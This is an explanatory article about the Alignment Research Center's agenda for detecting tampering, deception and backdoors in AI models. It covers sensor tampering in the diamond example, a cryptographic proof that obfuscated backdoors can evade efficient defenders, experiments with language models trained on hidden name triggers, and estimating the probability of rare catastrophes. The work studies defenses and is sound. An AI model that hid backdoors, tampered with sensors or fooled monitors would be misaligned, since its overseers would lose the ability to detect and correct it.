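**One approach is to make tampering harder than the task.** Developers could install many redundant sensors, attack them to find weaknesses, and use other AI systems to help. They would need only a very cautious way to judge whether a given record might involve tampering, not a sensor that always detects a takeover. Christiano worried that if a "sensor reading" means whatever ends up in a data center's files, a successful takeover can rewrite it. It also seemed to him that a world would be unstable if only the balance of physical force stopped the most capable systems from tampering.

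One approach is to catch tampering that happens only when something aims for it. It may be feasible to build sensors that nobody can fool by accident. A planner would then find tampering plans only if the system proposing them was aiming to tamper. That proposer might be able to distinguish this aim from the intended one, even though the predictor can't. Christiano saw this as the main obstacle, since a proposer might also find successful plans without distinguishing the mechanisms. But he couldn't easily adapt the prime number example to this case, which suggests it may be a different problem.

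Researchers could try to **define what a model "knows"** so that dangerous systems count as knowing when they are tampering. They could then design a detector for tampering the AI knows about, and check that the AI understands its situation well enough. A predictor that handles human faces the way the Fermat test handles primes has a very weak understanding of faces. Primality may be unusual in having little internal structure for a model to understand.

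ARC also considered a special feature of tampering that David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, describes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. If an AI carries out only half of a plan to tamper, the camera readings may conflict, with one showing the diamond and another an empty pedestal. If it carries out only half of an honest defense, the thief may get the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. Matolcsi doubted that this difference is enough to identify tampering. When a thief also attacks the cameras, half a defense leaves half of them exposed, so the readings conflict and the honest plan looks like tampering. ARC had no solution to this case.

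### Programs that hide how they work

Because of cryptography, the answer to both of ARC's questions could be no. An obfuscator scrambles a program without changing what the program does. If two circuits of the same size behave identically and one is scrambled with an indistinguishability obfuscator, no efficient algorithm can tell which one it was. A neural network scrambled this way could have a simple explanation that nobody can recover from its weights, and two mechanisms that nobody can tell apart.

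Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied the threat as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f from some class.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs, but it must differ at x*.
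4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be drawn at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could pick any two similar functions and an input on which the functions differ, and the defender could not tell which function was the original.

With unlimited computing time, the defender almost always wins if ε is small compared with 1/d, but not otherwise. The number d is the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. To win, the defender trains several new models on small samples of the given function's outputs and takes a majority vote of their predictions for the given input. If the result differs from the function's output, the defender reports a backdoor.

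This defense takes exponential time in general. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, that class also has an efficient defense. But Christiano and colleagues proved that, if two cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defense exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. In the proof, the attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker removes from the key whatever would reveal the output at x*, hard-codes the opposite output there, and scrambles the circuit. The new function differs from the original only at x*, and an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than a coin flip at telling the two functions apart.

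The theorem assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators both exist. Neither assumption has been proved, and proving the first would also settle whether P equals NP. The theorem needs both to hold only against attackers limited to polynomial time. A faster attack that still takes more than polynomial time would not refute them, though it could undermine a particular way of building an obfuscator.

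The theorem doesn't refute Benton's first claim, because any single backdoored circuit has a trivial discriminator, which checks whether the input is x*. If its assumptions hold, the theorem does refute the second claim, taken literally, because an algorithm that could produce discriminators from finished circuits would win the game. This example doesn't refute Christiano's version with a hint, since a defender who had the original key could compute the correct output at x* and compare it with the circuit's output.

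For simpler functions, examining the mechanism can take very little computation. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. On uniformly random inputs, a tree with 1,000 leaves has less than a one-in-a-million chance of ending 30 or more tests deep. A backdoor that changes the output on very few inputs needs a deep leaf, so the defender can raise an alarm whenever the given input reaches one. This takes no more time than running the tree once. Thomas Read found an obstacle to extending the idea. He wrote a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input, in which every gate receives each pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time. Checking each gate for rare input patterns therefore doesn't reveal the backdoor, although an equivalent way of writing the formula makes the rare event obvious.

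### Watching the training

ARC plans to counter the threat by building explanations during training instead of extracting them from finished weights. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the record of training to the attacker's secret key. Developers who see every step of a model's training have more information than the defender in the game, and perhaps enough to overcome any scrambling. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes that analyzing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, and describes monitoring training as *necessary* for methods that hold up against an adversary. The plan is to record each new structure as training adds it to the weights.

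This fits the earlier hope of finding explanations while the model is being trained. It also means the method would help only developers who have followed the training, not someone who has only the finished weights. Nobody has yet proved that a record of training is enough. ARC has suggested studying a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that ordinary training is unlikely to produce the exact construction in the proof, but they thought a looser kind of obfuscation was much more plausible. The game is also an imperfect model of deceptive alignment, because its trigger is random, while a deceptive model's own reasoning determines when it misbehaves. A defense that retrains models from scratch may work in the game only because of that randomness. In reality, the retraining could produce the same deception again.

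### Tests on "quirky" language models

Experiments so far have used much simpler detectors than the ones ARC hopes for. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob.

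The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names. Most measured how far a network's internal activity was from its activity on the easy questions, while others estimated how changes inside the network would affect the answer. An earlier version had only one name of each kind, and detectors could do well on it by recognizing "Alice", so the researchers used 16 names of each kind.

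No detector worked well on every task and model. Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random Bob-like case as more anomalous than a random Alice-like one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On every arithmetic task, the best detector scored at least 0.976 for both models. On judging the sentiment of a text, the best scores were 0.760 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. On questions about city populations, they were 0.987 for Mistral and 0.581 for Llama. Scores for Llama were also close to chance on three other tasks, but on those Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was little to detect.

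The most relevant cases are those where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer, since only the mechanism differs. The detector with the best average score, which could also learn from unlabeled test cases, scored 0.926 on these for Mistral and 0.806 for Llama. It did about as well when the answers differed, scoring 0.964 and 0.766. So the detectors were detecting more than wrong answers.

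These results are weak evidence about the worst case. Each of these tasks has an efficient discriminator, because the name in the prompt reveals the mechanism, so the low scores show only the limits of the detectors tested. The high scores come from detectors that look for statistical outliers without explaining anything, on simple tasks with simple triggers where nobody had tried to hide the mechanism. Johnston and colleagues thought such methods might be useful when the stakes are low, but were not yet reliable enough when the stakes are high.

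## How the questions were restated after 2022, and what has been shown

A search for explanations can fail because no explanation exists or because finding one takes too much computation. ARC's 2022 posts mostly did not distinguish these two risks, but ARC has since written a separate conjecture for each. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers it "very likely" that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but calls the bet that explanations can be found efficiently "much riskier".

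### Outrageous coincidences

The name for the existence claim, the no-coincidence principle, comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. According to this principle, if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that all ten digits are equally common in π, but if 3 made up 11% of the digits, mathematicians would expect there to be a reason, even if nobody could prove it.

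In February 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* restated this as a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. If n = 10, about a million inputs end in 10 zeros. In a circuit that behaves like a random shuffle, each of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in 10 zeros, so about 1,000 of them should. The chance that none does is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴.

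Some circuits have the property anyway. A circuit that flips every bit has it, because it turns the final zeros into ones. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some structure of this kind that can be pointed out. More precisely, it conjectures that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a string of advice. For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length would make the program accept, but it would reject 99% of random circuits whatever the advice.

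The conjecture lets the program wrongly accept the remaining 1% because a heuristic argument can be convincing and still be wrong. If the program had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

ARC first tried a simpler coincidence, a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. That version was too easy, because a program can check it without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, has also explained how to tell an outrageous coincidence from an ordinary one. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true for no reason, and the principle doesn't apply to those.

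Nobody has proved the conjecture. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. If that assumption holds, refuting any of those versions would also refute the original. ARC has said that a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks can be explained, and change direction. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't provide a way to find the advice.

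### The matching sampling principle

Under a more concrete test that ARC adopted in 2025, an explanation must help a program predict a model's average output. The program has to beat random sampling, which means running the model on random inputs and averaging the results. With 1/ε² inputs, sampling has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. For 10,000 inputs, ε is 0.01, so the typical error is 1% of the output's standard deviation.

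The matching sampling principle (MSP), as the Alignment Research Center states it, concerns a model M with weights θ. For each architecture there is an estimator G, and for any weights there is an explanation π of length O(|θ|), meaning at most a constant times the size of the weights. Given π, the estimator must meet three conditions for every ε:

1. It takes no longer than running the model 1/ε² times, up to a constant factor.
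2. Its expected squared error is no larger than that of 1/ε² samples.
3. It is mechanistic, meaning that it reasons from the model's structure.

In ARC's first draft, π could cheat by simply containing the average output. ARC therefore split the model's input into a context c and a remainder x. The explanation has to be ready before anyone draws c at random, and the estimator then has to predict the average over x for that particular c. The second condition becomes

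E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]].

If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, and no explanation of reasonable size can contain all the answers. The condition applies on average rather than to every c, because some c might encode a complicated program that π could not have accounted for in advance.

ARC aims only to match sampling because part of a model's behavior may have no structure to exploit. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but uses only the first ten, and outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 possible patterns. An explanation can include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but the 49% is an accident, so the estimator has to check the patterns one by one. If it has time for only 512 of them, it does slightly better than sampling. ARC expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do far better on trained networks, which have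 a lot of structure.

### What "mechanistic" rules out

The principle would be trivial without the third condition, because ordinary sampling meets the other two with an empty explanation. ARC has no definition of "mechanistic", though it says its opinions about what qualifies are strong enough to guide research.

Mike Winer, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives the rule of thumb that one should never assume unseen behavior resembles seen behavior. An estimator may check cases at random, but it must not extrapolate from them to the rest, just as the deductive estimator of 2022 was not allowed to extrapolate from the checked terms of a sum, which were all 7, to the unchecked ones.

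This is clearer than the 2022 distinction between inductive and deductive reasoning, but it is still not a definition. In practice, researchers can judge a proposed method largely by comparing it with sampling, because anyone can measure whether it is more accurate for the same amount of computation.

### Train and explain

The principle so far is only about whether an explanation exists. ARC's "train and explain" version adds the cost of finding it. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s, which fixes the starting weights and the choice of training data, into weights θ. For every such T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation π, with

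Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

The estimator must then match sampling on average over both seeds and contexts. E can build π while observing training, as in ARC's plan for handling obfuscated models. If E takes as long as T, running both takes twice as much computation as training alone.

This restates the first of the 2022 questions in nearly formal terms. Christiano had conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. The new version specifies the explanation's purpose and how accurate it has to make the estimator, leaving only the term "mechanistic" informal.

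Christiano's 2022 answer to the shell-game objection relied on a procedure for verifying explanations, but the new estimator may accept π without verifying it. Suppose training tries many sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is high by luck. An explainer that has access to the search can report this but has no short proof of it. ARC accepts such reports because the guarantee covers the whole procedure, on average over training runs. It does not provide a check on any single explanation.

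### One chance in 10¹⁸

ARC wants accurate estimates mainly for disasters too rare to show up in testing. Suppose a detector labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this roughly takes about 3 million samples if each condition is sampled separately, but about 10¹⁸ if the catastrophe is sampled directly.

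This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate that assumes independence. An explanation would have to establish from the model's structure which case applies.

Matching the squared error of sampling is also a weak requirement for events this rare. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that always guessing zero is already extremely accurate in absolute terms. Here that guess has a squared error of 10⁻³⁶, while 3 million direct samples have an expected squared error of about 3 × 10⁻²⁵. An estimator could therefore match sampling and reveal nothing about the danger, so it has to beat sampling by a wide margin to be useful for safety.

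### Results for random problems

ARC's first success was with random half-spaces. The problem is to estimate what fraction of all directions in a high-dimensional space lies within 90 degrees of every one of k random directions. This fraction is also the probability that all k neurons in a one-layer network with random weights are active. ARC's method takes in one direction at a time and simplifies the result to a low-degree polynomial after each step.

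In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reported that this method roughly matches sampling, up to logarithmic factors. A related method does the same for counting the solutions of random logic formulas. ARC is further behind on permanents, which are like determinants except that every term is added. In 2025 it listed permanents of random tables of +1s and −1s among its solved problems, but matching sampling turned out to be trivial for those tables. The case with entries of 0 and 1 is harder.

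The strongest result concerns multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, their estimator of the expected output reaches a squared error of order ε² in time O(n/ε²), where n is the number of neurons per layer. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the estimator is faster by a factor of n, provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n².

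The method is a version of cumulant propagation, which ARC proposed in 2022. Correlations between different neurons shrink as the network gets wider, but terms in which the same neuron appears more than once do not, so the new version calculates those terms more carefully. Without this and a related correction, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time, and ARC's unoptimized code often takes longer to run than sampling.

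Wu and colleagues also estimated the probability that an output exceeds a high threshold. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, they kept the relative error below 30% for probabilities as low as about one in 570,000. At that probability, sampling with the same computation is less accurate than guessing zero, so this result does meet the higher standard for rare events.

None of this tests whether explanations can be found, since random weights contain no learned structure and π is therefore empty. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares these networks to the base case of a proof by induction, with trained networks as the much harder inductive step. The method tracks small departures from a normal distribution, starting with the simplest. In a trained network, a few complicated departures may matter most, and an explanation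 would have to identify them.

ARC has since offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimators, but the contest still uses random networks. AIcrowd, which hosts it, calls the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard".

### Trained networks

ARC's first serious attempt to account for training used two-layer networks with a very wide hidden layer. The first layer's weights stay random, and gradient descent trains only the second. π contains tables that summarize the trained function, and ARC believed that an explainer could learn them during training. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from those tables. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to approximate the sum by brute force. For layers that are merely large, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress in 2025.

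The other test is AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that ARC released in January 2026. They perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. In Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, to explain a model means to produce a mechanistic estimate of its loss or, as here, its accuracy. ARC described three models for the second-largest task:

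| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

ARC measures how fully it understands the smallest model by counting the bits of surprise that remain in an explanation, including any surprising facts the explanation relies on. The signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, and four comparisons account for another 4. In two regions, a pair of coefficients also has to agree to within one part in 2¹¹, which adds about 22 bits. The total of 40 bits is plausibly no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, which would leave nothing to explain. This analysis checks the model piece by piece, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth.

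In the 432-parameter model, ARC identified what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons do. They keep track of maximums, such as the largest number so far or the largest with one number left out. Researchers used this idea to build a better network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other neurons have many connections, and ARC could not turn the partial account into an estimate of the model's accuracy that competes with sampling. ARC would consider doing so a major breakthrough.

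In comments on *Returning to ARC*, one reader claimed to have calculated this model's accuracy exactly from its weights, using code that was still private. In his 31 August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still called the models uninterpreted. Winer concedes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which learned structure has to be found and used.

### What has to be explained?

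David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very skeptical of the plan. One of Matolcsi's main objections is that some facts have no explanation inside a model. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because people usually do. People do so for reasons in American history that can't be found in the network, so an explanation of GPT-2 has to accept the pattern as a brute fact. But if brute facts are allowed, it's hard to say why "the model behaves nicely when asked to" shouldn't be one, and accepting that would hide the deception ARC wants to find.

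A search for explanations could also explain more than it needs to. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has not learned a theory that connects them. An algorithm that looks for the best explanation might try to rediscover the theory of gravity. It could then need far more compute than training did and run out of time before it reached anything dangerous.

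*Low Probability Estimation*, another of Matolcsi's posts, applies the problem to rare disasters. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties were independent, all three would occur together in about 8 prompts per trillion. But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others, and that correlation depends on the people who write prompts. ARC's answer at the time was that an explanation needs to contain only as much knowledge as the model does. Matolcsi never understood what that meant, and doubted that most models "know" how often they will misbehave.

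A researcher at ARC conceded that no realistic application can avoid the problem, but thought it would be easier to tackle once ARC had a working notion of explanation. Christiano gave a fuller answer in 2026, after returning to ARC. He now holds that there are no brute facts in a purely computational setting and that everything has to be explained. ARC was once willing to accept the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact. It now expects an explanation to predict how much losing the queen lowers a network's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than playing out games would.

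Christiano also thinks ARC no longer has to decide which facts deserve an explanation. The explanation covers all the structure the model has learned, and the estimator handles unstructured details as it gets more computing time. For data from the world, ARC would learn facts about the data in the usual way and prefer simple ones, such as "Obama follows Barack." The claim "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it would be a poor candidate for a brute fact, meaning one accepted without explanation.

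Winer adds a reason for treating the world and the model differently. Training has optimized the model's weights to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has optimized the world that way. Developers can therefore learn about the world from samples as long as they don't trust samples of the model.

These replies make a much clearer distinction than ARC had in 2025, though ARC has done little concrete work on real data. They also make the plan more ambitious, as Christiano acknowledges. AlgZoo is a purely computational setting with precisely defined inputs, so ARC can't attribute its failure there to the messiness of the world. Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but felt too far from the work to respond in detail.

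### Aligned to what?

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* raised an objection that would remain even if ARC could explain everything. Whether an action is aligned depends on what somebody wanted, what they misunderstood, who else is affected and what happens next. Knowing how an employee's brain works isn't enough to judge whether the employee served a manager's intent. Similarly, a model's weights determine what it computes but not which differences in that computation matter to people.

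Christiano did not answer this comment directly, but he replied to a related question from the next commenter, who asked how a loss function built from an explanation would keep its intended meaning. He said ARC is working first on precisely defined computational phenomena and will later turn to things people can observe. The hard part is referring to something hidden, such as the diamond itself, as the cause of certain patterns in observations. He has ideas about this, but called them "far from a complete story".

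The objection is stronger against a claim to solve alignment than against ARC's original problem. Eliciting latent knowledge counted only clear cases, in which the model knows its answer is wrong, and the commenter accepted that explanations could give strong assurance about properties people can specify. But ARC now hopes to train models against its estimates, which requires a mathematical description of good behavior. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda.

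### The 2022 forecast in 2026

Finding explanations is still the main risk, as it was in 2022. Christiano expected significant progress on other steps within six months, but those steps have not gone as he predicted. ARC has a benchmark for explanations but no full definition of them. Winer says mechanistic anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, so the question of telling mechanisms apart has no counterpart to "train and explain".

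ARC lists anomaly detection as optional in its current pipeline. The main plan is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably low. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggests using the estimator to estimate how likely it is that an investigation would find something badly wrong. This estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, even though the estimator never reports what the model is "trying" to do.

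This fails if the takeover would fool the investigators too. In its 2025 plan, the Alignment Research Center recognized a similar danger, that a model could outsmart the catastrophe detector, and relied on anomaly detection to deal with it. Setting aside the work on anomaly detection leaves the fake diamond problem from 2021 unsolved.

Christiano returned in 2026 as ARC's executive director. He puts the odds on efficient explanation at less than 50-50, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals are to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, to do the same for models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He thinks failure may well be apparent within 6 to 12 months. Winer would judge ARC's progress by whether it can solve simple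 examples with learned structure, and says continued failure on those would be "a huge red flag".
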